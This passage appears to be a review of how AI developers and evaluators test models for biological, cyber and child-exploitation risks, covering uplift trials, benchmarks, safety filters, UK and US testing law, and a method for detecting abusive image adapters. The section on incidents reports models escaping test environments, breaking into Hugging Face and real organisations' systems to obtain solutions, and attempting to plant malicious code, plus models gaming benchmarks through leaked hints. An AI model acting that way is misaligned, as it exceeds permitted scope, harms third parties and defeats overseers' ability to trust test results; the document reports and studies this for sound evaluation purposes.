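Nobody carried out the plans in Amazon's study, so its scores depend on experts' predictions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how well people did practical laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

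The participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Staff gave the participants goals but no instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without their safety classifiers. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

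Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant, although the group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059).

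The model group did better on finer measures. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed the step. The model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After seeing the low completion rates, the team designed an analysis that combined all the tasks. Their best estimate was that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean that models reduce the chance of success, to 2.62 times.

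The participants' records help explain why models with strong benchmark scores helped people so little. The models gave workable instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. People with models asked for materials sooner, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. About 40% of them never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle cells in a way that text can't. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

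### Small trials, older models and later results

A trial that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The work was much harder than they expected, and with only nine successes, the trial's statistical power, or chance of detecting an effect of a given size, was about 36% for a doubling of the odds of success. Such a doubling would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%, which could matter greatly if many people tried. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect of the models then available on this kind of work, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

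The models are also out of date. Participants mostly used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Later models seem stronger on one of the tasks where those models failed. In Meta's tests, Muse Spark correctly answered 97.3% of questions about analysing and editing DNA sequences when given suitable software tools. A novice would still need to know when to use such tools, and better sequence design would not improve their manual skills.

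Trials using computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and programming tasks, some with a 13-hour limit. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

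In many cases, however, the models scored higher on their own than the novices did with their help. This helps to interpret the fourfold gain, because when a task only requires a correct answer on a screen, a person can do well by copying the model's answer. Many participants would have scored higher if they had done so more often. In a laboratory, a person still has to carry out the physical work after the model has answered. The results of the two trials are therefore compatible, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, draws the same contrast between digital and physical tasks.

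*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern in the cell-growing task and found no significant sign of it, but all their participants were close to beginners, so the trial could hardly have detected it. If the review is right, trials that recruit only novices will underestimate how much a model could help a more capable attacker.

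Gupta and colleagues list several attack-planning trials that preceded their own, with mixed results. RAND compared 15 teams using models from 2023 and found no significant effect. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild effect. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, but each group had only eight to ten people. These trials used different models, scoring methods and participants, so the larger effect in 2025 doesn't establish a trend, though it is consistent with newer models being more helpful.

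The November 2026 *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to make a dangerous virus, with either Beam or another model, Kimi K3, as their only source. The trial found no significant difference between the models, but it had few participants and one result was far from the rest. Beam's developer concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The trial doesn't support that conclusion, because every participant used a model and so neither model could be compared with an ordinary internet search.

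### What STREAM asks developers to publish

Readers can weigh results like these only if developers explain how they got them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which they developed with advice from 23 experts in government, research, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that the test is relevant to
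- how the developer built and graded the test
- how it got the model to perform at its best
- the results and their uncertainty
- a comparison, usually with human experts
- how the developer interpreted the results

A report gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and none for missing it. To meet the criteria, a developer should, for example, state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. If a model graded the answers, the developer should name that model and say whether anyone compared its grades with a person's.

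Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which predate the standard. Together, the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, counting a criterion if any test in any report met it. No single test in the Claude report met more than 11 of the 23 criteria, and no single test in the Gemini report met more than five of the 19 that applied to it. None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of how the developer prompted the model, or a statement of what evidence would overturn its conclusions.

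Meta's tests of hard steps would also lose points. Meta states the number of tasks, the cut-offs and the reasons for leaving out critical failures, which is more than many developers disclose. But it doesn't identify the judge or say whether it chose the 50% and 70% cut-offs before seeing the scores.

Some details should stay private. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts information about biological safety tests into three levels: benchmark results and main findings, which developers can publish; detailed threat models and methods, which they can share with trusted groups; and specific weaknesses of a model, which they can disclose only in private. STREAM gives a developer credit for a sensitive detail left out of its report if the developer gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's confirmation.

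STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it completely. McCaslin and colleagues also limited the first version to benchmarks and offered only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. Its scoring therefore does not cover expert red teaming or uplift trials, the evidence behind Anthropic's decision on CB-2 and Amazon's radiological safeguards.

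## Cyber-attack: tests that a machine can score

Evaluators can test a model's attacks more directly in cybersecurity than in biology. They build a practice computer, let the model attack it, and have a program check whether the attack succeeded.

The most common check uses a flag, a secret string that the evaluator stores where only a successful intruder can read it. The model passes if it submits this string. Other checks feed the model's input to flawed software and record whether the software crashes. Neither kind of check depends on how the model words its answer or on an LLM judge's opinion of it.

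Automated scoring can also give partial credit. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and divides each attack into 16 checkpoints, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. The checker repeats parts of the attack with the memory rearranged, so an attack that works for only one arrangement doesn't count. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 passed an average of 11.8 checkpoints when it worked without interruption. It took full control in 222 of 410 runs. Half of the 410 runs included reminders to keep trying if it stopped early.

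Partial credit lets a test measure separately abilities that a single score would combine. In another Anthropic test, models looked for unknown flaws in 228 open-source projects. Mythos 5.1 caused at least a crash in 78.7% of trials and Claude Opus 5 in 79.4%, but Mythos 5.1 took control of the program on 17 targets and Opus 5 on only four.

### Short puzzles, known flaws and whole networks

The shortest tests, such as those in Cybench, are puzzles in the style of hacking competitions. Each has one target and usually needs one kind of skill, like breaking a weak cipher.

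Tests on known flaws use real software. In CyberGym, the model reads a description of a flaw and has to write an input that triggers it. In ExploitGym, the model receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into an attack that runs unauthorised code and reads a flag.

The longest tests simulate an attack on a whole network. CyScenarioBench, from the security-testing company Irregular, has ten scenarios in which the model has to find a way in, move from one machine to another, and reach a final objective.

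Meta's July report gives results for three models on these tests and one result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer results are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. They come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

| Model | Cybench | CyberGym | ExploitGym | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 92.9% | 59.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
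| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0% | 78.8% | – | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 81.8% | 14.8% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 24.9% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 42.4% | 59% |

The comparisons are approximate because developers used different tools and limits. For example, Meta's summary table lists Muse Spark 1.1's ExploitGym score of 0.8% next to a GPT-5.5 score from two-hour runs. The 0.8% matches Muse Spark's result with four hours per task, so the table above uses its two-hour result instead.

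Muse Spark 1.1 scores only seven percentage points below GPT-5.5 on Cybench, but GPT-5.5 succeeds about fifty times as often on CyScenarioBench. Cybench is close to saturated, so CyScenarioBench's longer scenarios are better for comparing strong models.

The gap between Muse Spark 1.1's scores, 92.9% on Cybench and 0.5% on whole attacks, is harder to interpret. If an attack had ten independent steps, each as hard as a Cybench puzzle, a model that completed 92.9% of such steps would complete the whole attack about 48% of the time. Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded once in 200 attempts, so accumulated small failures can't explain most of the gap. The steps are probably harder inside a network, where nobody tells the model which machine matters or whether an earlier mistake has blocked its route.

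The 0.5% also does not reflect partial progress. Muse Spark 1.1 gained initial access in six of the ten scenarios and moved further into the network in four. The first Muse Spark gained initial access in three and moved no further in any of them.

The two scores are relevant to different kinds of attacker. Someone skilled enough to plan an operation could use a model that solves single steps, but an unskilled attacker would need one that can carry out nearly all of it. A model meets Meta's high-risk threshold if it could contribute substantially to an attack, and Meta could not rule this out for Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards, despite the 0.5% result.

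GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten long scenarios, so a low score on them may soon stop being reassuring.

### Irregular's assessment of the first Muse Spark

Irregular designs and runs tests, and in its reports it interprets scores that a program has calculated. Its *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how the first Muse Spark did on CyScenarioBench and on a set of short, isolated tasks. The model reliably solved the straightforward tasks and could use well-known techniques within a single step. On CyScenarioBench, it surveyed its targets competently and sometimes gained initial access, but it completed none of the scenarios. It did worse when it had to plan over a long period, move between machines, or use what it had learned in one phase of an attack in the next.

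Irregular concluded that the model might help a skilled operator with narrow tasks but did not materially change the threat from cyber-attacks. It also warned that the results measure help with offensive reasoning, not success against real targets. Both fit the scores, but Irregular was working with Meta and published few numbers that outsiders could use to check its conclusions.

One number Irregular published doesn't seem to match Meta's. Irregular reported that the model solved four of the six hardest isolated tasks at least once. Meta's July results for the same model, on a set from Irregular that also has six tasks at the top two levels, imply that it solved two of them in 20 attempts. The runs may have differed in tools, time limits or the tasks themselves. Such differences can change a score even when a program checks every flag correctly.

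People are also needed to make the scenarios realistic. For a newer test, FrontierCyber, Irregular chose current software and hardware, without planting any flaws in it, and set objectives that a program could verify. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's predictions of each challenge's difficulty were only partly right. Astra solved 63% of the challenges predicted to be easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top group, "Elite".

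### Leaked answers, shortcuts and faulty graders

A program can check whether the model found the right flag. To learn how, evaluators have to read the transcript, which records the model's actions and, where available, its reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested. In one run, however, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control of the program. OpenAI believes that knowledge of old flaws may have inflated the score.

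OpenAI therefore built another version from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Contamination may not explain the whole difference. The original score gives partial credit and counts a flaw as fully solved if any of five attempts takes control, whereas OpenAI describes the newer results as how often the model took control. The newer flaws could also be harder to exploit.

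ExploitGym checks for the same shortcut with an LLM judge. After a model captures the flag, the judge examines the run and decides whether the model used the intended flaw. The judge's verdicts have been compared with expert audits, but in Anthropic's results each model judged its own runs and could have repeated its own mistakes.

Automated graders can also mark correct work as wrong. In SEC-bench Pro, models look for flaws in large JavaScript engines, and the benchmark's public grader is meant to trace each crash to its cause. OpenAI found that the grader wasn't accurate enough at this, which limited the score even a perfect model could get. OpenAI added another AI agent to audit the runs and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

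Even a small detail can leak information about a test's answer. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to pick out proteins that bind to a target without being told how many there were. Some early versions of Astra worked out that there was only one, because the name of a software setting contained the words "single_true". OpenAI found this by analysing transcripts, and the leak was one reason it decided to retire the test.

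Transcripts can also show why a model failed. On CyberGym, Meta found that Muse Spark 1.1 usually located the faulty code but often couldn't write an input precise enough to reach it. The model seldom used a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. When it did, it succeeded in 73% of runs, compared with 57% otherwise. Meta concluded that the model used its existing tools poorly. If so, its score of 59.0% underestimates what it could do with better prompting. But the model may also have used the debugger mainly on easier tasks.

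### Severity and comparison with skilled people

During FrontierCyber, Astra found several previously unreported flaws, including ones in a widely used database system and a browser's JavaScript engine. A program could confirm that each attack worked, but people had to decide how serious it was. Irregular noted that a complete attack on an ordinary browser would need a second flaw, because the browser test ran with one layer of protection turned off. The database flaw was more serious because an attacker with network access could use it to run commands on the server.

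Experts can draw different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, and OpenAI judged that Astra met it. Irregular reported that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI had more evidence, because it had also run its own expert-led tests on hardened browsers and operating systems. The two companies may also define "hardened" differently, which can't be resolved by automated scoring.

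Scores are easier to understand when compared with what skilled people can do. AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. By late 2025, models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and one had completed a task that typically requires more than ten years of experience. AISI also estimated that the length of task a model could complete was doubling about every eight months. These lengths are experts' estimates of how long a task would take a person, not measured times, so errors in them would affect the trend.

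AISI later tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model completed the attack in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The simulation lacks some of a real company's defences, such as staff who might notice an intruder and shut it out.

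### Fraud and requests for misuse

Fraud is a cyber capability that a program can't check, because success depends on persuading a person. Meta uses 852 scenarios in which the model tries to talk a sceptical simulated victim into an action such as clicking a link. An LLM judge rates each attempt for believability, consistency and how long it stays plausible, and these ratings become a score out of 100. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 5.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the four models, at 13.7. The scores measure how well a model fools another model, which may differ from how well it fools people.

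Tests of misuse requests have no flag either. A security engineer and an intruder may ask the same question about the same code, so the grader has to infer the user's purpose and decide how much detail is too much. The grader may accept an explanation of how a type of flaw arises but reject a working attack on a named system.

One of Meta's private test sets targets this ambiguity with 80 requests for forbidden help, mostly phrased as the everyday work of people such as IT administrators. A model that takes the stated job at face value will answer them, but treating all such claims as false would mean refusing real administrators too. On harmless cyber questions, Muse Spark 1.1 had a false refusal rate of 5.7%, compared with 2.2% for Opus 4.8, 1.3% for GPT-5.5 and 0.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

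When Meta asked models to carry out malicious tasks with software tools, Muse Spark 1.1 complied with 0.7% of the requests and the other three models with 6.9% to 8.6%. Meta wrote the requests to match its own policy, so some of the difference may come from what each developer allows, as with refusals on biology.

### Anthropic's tests of what its filters cover

Anthropic's policy for Claude Fable 5.1 relies partly on the kind of work a user requests, which is easier to observe than intent. The model is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which is software as programmers write it. Anthropic's filters should block the same search in compiled software, the form companies usually distribute. Defenders often have their own source code, while attackers more often have only the compiled product. The rule is imperfect because attackers can also read open-source code, and Anthropic acknowledges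 that some people examine compiled software for innocent reasons.

Three tests check whether the filters follow the policy. The first measures sensitivity on examples from every category of harmful cyber activity that the filters should block. Fable 5.1's filters got a perfect score, but if the test had 300 examples, for instance, a filter that missed up to 1% of similar requests could also get a perfect score.

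The second test uses real requests to find software flaws, divided into those with compiled software and those with source code. A good filter blocks the first group and allows the second. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer source-code requests than Fable 5. Both groups are necessary because a test with only source-code requests would not have revealed that Claude Sonnet 5's filters missed some of the compiled group.

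The third test covers ordinary defensive work, such as fixing known flaws and responding to a break-in. Anthropic sampled cyber-related conversations with two older models and had an LLM pick out those that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1's filters blocked far fewer of these conversations than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's and Sonnet 5's. Anthropic chose the wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable.

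Real conversations make these tests more realistic than invented prompts would, but the way they were sampled may make the filters look better than they are. Anthropic found the requests for the second test with probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. The first stage of its filter is also a probe. If both kinds of probe miss the same requests, the test will not include them. LLM graders assigned the labels in the second and third tests, and the card does not report how often the graders agreed with people in either test. Separate tests measure how well the filters withstand deliberate attack.

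When filters block a request to Fable 5.1, most Anthropic services pass it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The filters consistently triggered on Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 is no more useful for cyber-attacks than Opus 4.8 and published no separate capability scores for Fable 5.1. That conclusion depends heavily on the filters catching real misuse as reliably as they catch test tasks.

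### When tests reached real systems

In July and August 2026, developers and evaluators disclosed that models had acted on real systems during cyber tests. OpenAI (2026) gave the first account on 21 July, reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped an isolated environment during an ExploitGym test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain the test's solutions. A grader that checked only whether an attack worked would have accepted an attack copied from those solutions.

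Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations in six test runs. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had reached a real website because of a similar mistake at Irregular.

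AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

These incidents make automated cyber tests slower and more expensive to run safely. OpenAI introduced stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity", and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found suspicious transcripts. AISI used to give models internet access in its simulated networks by default, but now requires a reason for doing so. Real attackers can download tools, so a test without internet access may underestimate what a model can do, but a test that allows access needs tight limits on what the model can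 reach.

Capability tests also remove the safeguards that might have stopped the models. Anthropic and OpenAI say their product safeguards would have blocked or detected the behaviour. Turning these back on would defeat the purpose of a capability test, but evaluators can add a monitor that stops a run when the model leaves the permitted area, without limiting what it does inside. AISI had no monitor designed for this. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the activity began.

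Anthropic searched 141,006 runs to find the six, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Reading every transcript at ten minutes each would take people about 23,500 hours, and a random sample of 1% of the runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Software therefore has to scan every transcript and pass the suspicious ones to people. AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading in its own investigation.

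Evaluators need to write the model's instructions as carefully as they set up the network. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the intended scope. AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. These checks should also make the scores more accurate, since failure on an impossible task doesn't show that a model lacks the skill.

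## Child exploitation: testing where the output itself may be illegal

Unlike a successful cyber test, which leaves a broken practice computer, a successful test for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) produces material that is a crime to make or hold in many countries, even for a tester. Text and images therefore need different tests. Developers can usually send written requests to a language model and grade its written answers, with some legal care, but they can't do the same with a model that generates images.

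### What a text model must refuse, and what it must answer

A child safety test for a text model includes requests for sexual descriptions of children, including in fiction and role-play. It also includes requests for help with grooming (winning a child's trust to abuse them) and for guidance for existing offenders. Anthropic also includes attempts to make the model defend practices such as child marriage, and requests for technical help with building or scaling systems that generate or distribute abuse material.

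Many legitimate requests use the same vocabulary as harmful ones, so a model that refused every request that mentions both children and sex would refuse them too. A parent may ask which messages from an adult to their child are cause for concern, and a teacher may need a lesson on online safety. A survivor may want to describe what happened and find support. A moderator may ask whether a conversation between two users breaks a platform's rules.

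Some of these cases are much easier to grade than others. A sexual description of a child breaks the policy whoever asks for it, so the grader only has to recognise it. Whether an explanation of grooming is acceptable depends on how much detail it gives and whether that detail helps someone notice abuse or commit it. Careful graders can disagree about such an answer, and a user can move towards it gradually over several messages.

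### Anthropic's tests and results

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports two kinds of child safety test. In the first, Anthropic sends the model single messages in seven languages, some clearly harmful and some clearly harmless, and measures how often it avoids helping with the harmful ones and how often it refuses the harmless ones.

The second test uses whole conversations. Anthropic's policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, aim and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout, under a child-safety rubric. Policy experts then read transcripts to identify the kinds of mistakes that led to the score.

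| Model | Single harmful messages: harmless answers (API) | Conversations: appropriate throughout (API) | Conversations: appropriate throughout (Claude.ai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.90% | 84% ± 6 | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 86% ± 4 | 99% ± 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 99.95% | 88% ± 3 | 96% ± 2 |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 88% ± 5 | 98% ± 2 |
| Mythos 5 | 100% | 89% ± 5 | – |

The API columns show the model without standing instructions, and the Claude.ai column shows it with the instructions that Anthropic's consumer product adds. None of the results include the further filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses in production.

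The single-message test is saturated, with Fable 5.1 failing only 0.1% of the time. It also refused none of the harmless messages on the API and 0.17% on Claude.ai. The test conversations are more informative, because Fable 5.1 behaved inappropriately at some point in about one in six of them. The two failure rates aren't comparable, since a conversation gives the model many chances to fail and counts as a failure if it does so once.

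Anthropic correctly says the conversation results are within the margin of error of those for recent models, but the margins are wide. If ± 6 points is a 95% interval and the conversations are independent, Fable 5.1's score comes from about 140 of them. An evaluator would need roughly 730 conversations per model for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 89% to 84%. The perfect score on Claude.ai is also uncertain, because with no failures in 140 conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2%.

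The experts' reading showed that Mythos 5.1 reliably refused openly abusive requests and often pointed users to help with reporting abuse or recovering from it. It failed in some conversations by taking an academic or protective purpose at face value and giving operational detail on subjects such as grooming tactics. Anthropic concluded that this detail would not meaningfully help an offender, because child-protection literature is just as detailed.

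Each fact may be available in a leaflet, but a model can also apply general facts to the situation a user describes, so their availability doesn't settle how much the conversation would help. Anthropic based its conclusion on expert opinion, without comparing the model against a search engine as weapons evaluators do.

A few answers to the technical requests gave some help under limited conditions. Anthropic says the model did about as well as Mythos 5 and that production filters made such answers rarer, but it gives no rate for either.

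### The law on testing in the United States

Claude produces only text. For a developer whose model makes images, the equivalent test would be to ask for an abusive image and check whether the model refuses. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) points out that US law forbids attempts to generate CSAM regardless of intent or success, so the test is unlawful even if the tester expects the model to refuse.

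*Position* (2026), a paper on open problems in preventing AI-generated CSAM, describes the same obstacle for researchers who want to learn what a model was trained on. The usual techniques prompt the model to reproduce its training data, which here would mean prompting it for CSAM.

Researchers at Stanford have recommended that Congress let companies test their models without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* summarises a narrower bill, which would protect developers from civil lawsuits if they follow a federal framework for finding and removing CSAM in training data. The bill doesn't cover testing a model's output or protect developers from prosecution, so even if it passed, they still couldn't test an image model by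 asking it for CSAM.

Written answers carry less legal risk than images. US federal child pornography law covers visual depictions, so text usually falls outside it, although obscenity law can still apply.

### The UK's power to authorise testers

The UK has chosen to license testing of whether an AI can produce CSAM. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies were "legally blocked" from such testing or faced "significant legal risk" if they did it. They therefore could not tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a fix had worked.

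Parliament addressed this problem in the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026), published in May, confirms that the Act contains a "Technology Testing Defence". The defence gives ministers a power to permit testing, and has no effect until they use it.

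Before anyone can use it, ministers must write regulations and both Houses of Parliament must approve them. The Secretary of State can then authorise particular testers without a further vote, and can attach conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The regulations may make it an offence, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions. The memorandum defines testing broadly enough to cover both a model that someone has adapted to make CSAM and an ordinary model that might be capable of making it.

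In the UK government's announcement of the plan, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers said they could authorise testing by AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online. The May factsheet names no authorised tester. Without regulations and an authorisation, a developer faces the same legal risk as before the Act.

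The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which contains the offence for England and Wales, was still not in force after the first main round of provisions took effect on 29 June. The section provides defences for work to prevent, detect or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies and for the regulator Ofcom. A platform that examines a suspicious upload might rely on the first defence, but it would have to prove its purpose in court. The factsheet says the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers.

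Testing text output can also carry legal risk in the UK. Existing law makes it an offence to possess an item containing advice or guidance about abusing children sexually, and a saved transcript could be such an item. The Act extends this offence to guidance on making abuse images with AI, though that change was also not yet in force after June. The new Scottish version of the offence has a defence for people with a legitimate reason to hold the material, which a tester could try to use. Evaluators who store thousands of harmful answers for later grading still need legal advice and tight control over who can open the files.

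Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which is already in force, may increase the need for testing because it lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to AI services. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have published draft regulations by then. If those duties take effect before the testing regulations, companies could become responsible for preventing illegal images without permission to test for them.

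### Testing the parts that are lawful

A developer without authorisation can still test the parts of an image system that don't produce images. Many products pass a user's request through a text filter or a language model before it reaches the image generator. The developer can disconnect the generator, send written requests to that first stage, and count how many it stops. Lawyers would have to approve the set-up. A serious limitation is that the test can't show what the generator would make from a request that the filter missed.

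Developers can also test related concepts that are lawful, such as by checking in separate, innocent requests whether an image model can depict adult nudity and whether it can depict realistic children. If the model can't do one of these, it is less likely to be able to combine them. If it can do both, the developer learns little, because such a model may have entirely lawful uses.

Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a study which found that filtering training data could not fully prevent a model from generating abusive images of children, since the model can combine what it learned from harmless pictures of children with what it learned from adult sexual content. A developer who removes every abusive image from the training data therefore can't assume that the model is unable to produce them.

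### Auditing an image model without making an image

The gap matters most for models that people modify and share. Anyone can specialise an open image model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which produces a small file of changes called an adapter. Offenders use adapters to make abuse images, sometimes of a particular child. Platforms that host hundreds of thousands of adapters need to find the abusive ones, but can't lawfully do so by running them and looking at the images.

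Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and the child safety charity Thorn, published a possible solution in April 2026, and MIT publicised it in July. It uses the way these image models start with random noise and remove it in many small steps, until the result can be decoded into a picture. At each step, the model's internal layers produce numbers called activations, which reflect the picture it is forming.

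The method, Gaussian probing, loads an adapter into its base model and supplies random noise with no text request. It records the activations at each step and averages them over all the steps and many samples of noise:

Φ(Δ) = (1/*m*) Σ*ⱼ* [(1/*T*) Σ*ₜ* *H*⁽*ᵗ*⁾(Δ; *νⱼ*)]

Here Δ is the adapter, *νⱼ* is one of *m* noise samples, *T* is the number of steps, and *H* is the set of activations at step *t*. The result, Φ, is a list of numbers that summarises how the adapter changes the model's behaviour. A simple classifier, trained on adapters whose content is known, then predicts what kind of material the adapter was trained on. The process requires no written prompt and never decodes a picture.

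The team first tested the method on lawful material. For each of three base models, they trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the training settings so that the classifier couldn't rely on the makers' habits. A simpler method, which uses a compressed version of the adapter's raw numbers, sometimes scored higher, partly because it recognised which collection of images an adapter was trained on.

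The difference became clear when the team rescaled the numbers in adapters from the hosting site CivitAI. The simpler method's AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while the AUROC of Gaussian probing rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

For the main test, authorised organisations held adapters specialised for CSAM. The researchers neither possessed them nor generated any images. They compared these adapters with around 1,000 from CivitAI, some ordinary and some sexual but apparently lawful. Gaussian probing identified every CSAM adapter:

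| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | Missed | Highest miss rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 0 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4% |

MIT's announcement, published on WebWire as *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, reports "100 percent accuracy" in identifying CSAM adapters. That figure is the method's sensitivity and doesn't account for false alarms. On FLUX.1-dev, the classifier labelled 4.21% of the ordinary adapters and 1.90% of the adult ones as CSAM. For the other two models, it mislabelled fewer than 1% of the ordinary adapters. Some of the flagged adult adapters may have been trained on CSAM, so there could be fewer errors in that group than the figure suggests. The FLUX test also used only four noise samples per adapter, against 512 for the other models, because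 of computing and security constraints.

When abusive adapters are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 FLUX adapters, of which 100 are specialised for CSAM. At the reported rates, the classifier would flag all 100 along with about 4,200 harmless ones, so only one flag in 43 would be correct. Moderators can't resolve doubtful cases by running the model, as they could with most other kinds of content, because the output itself may be illegal. The platform has to rely on the uploader's description, sample pictures and history, or send the case to an organisation with legal authority to investigate.

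The CSAM adapters came from sources that the researchers keep secret, while the others came from CivitAI. If the two groups were trained differently, the classifier may have learned some of that difference instead of the content. The tests on lawful material make this less likely for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, where Gaussian probing responded mainly to content. For SDXL, it also seemed to respond to the source of the training images.

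Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against reading their result as near-perfect detection in practice. They tested only adapters trained directly on harmful material, though a model can acquire the capability in other ways, and they don't know whether the approach would work on a complete base model. The approach therefore can't yet replace the missing test for a company's own image generator.

### Reading the adapter's numbers alone

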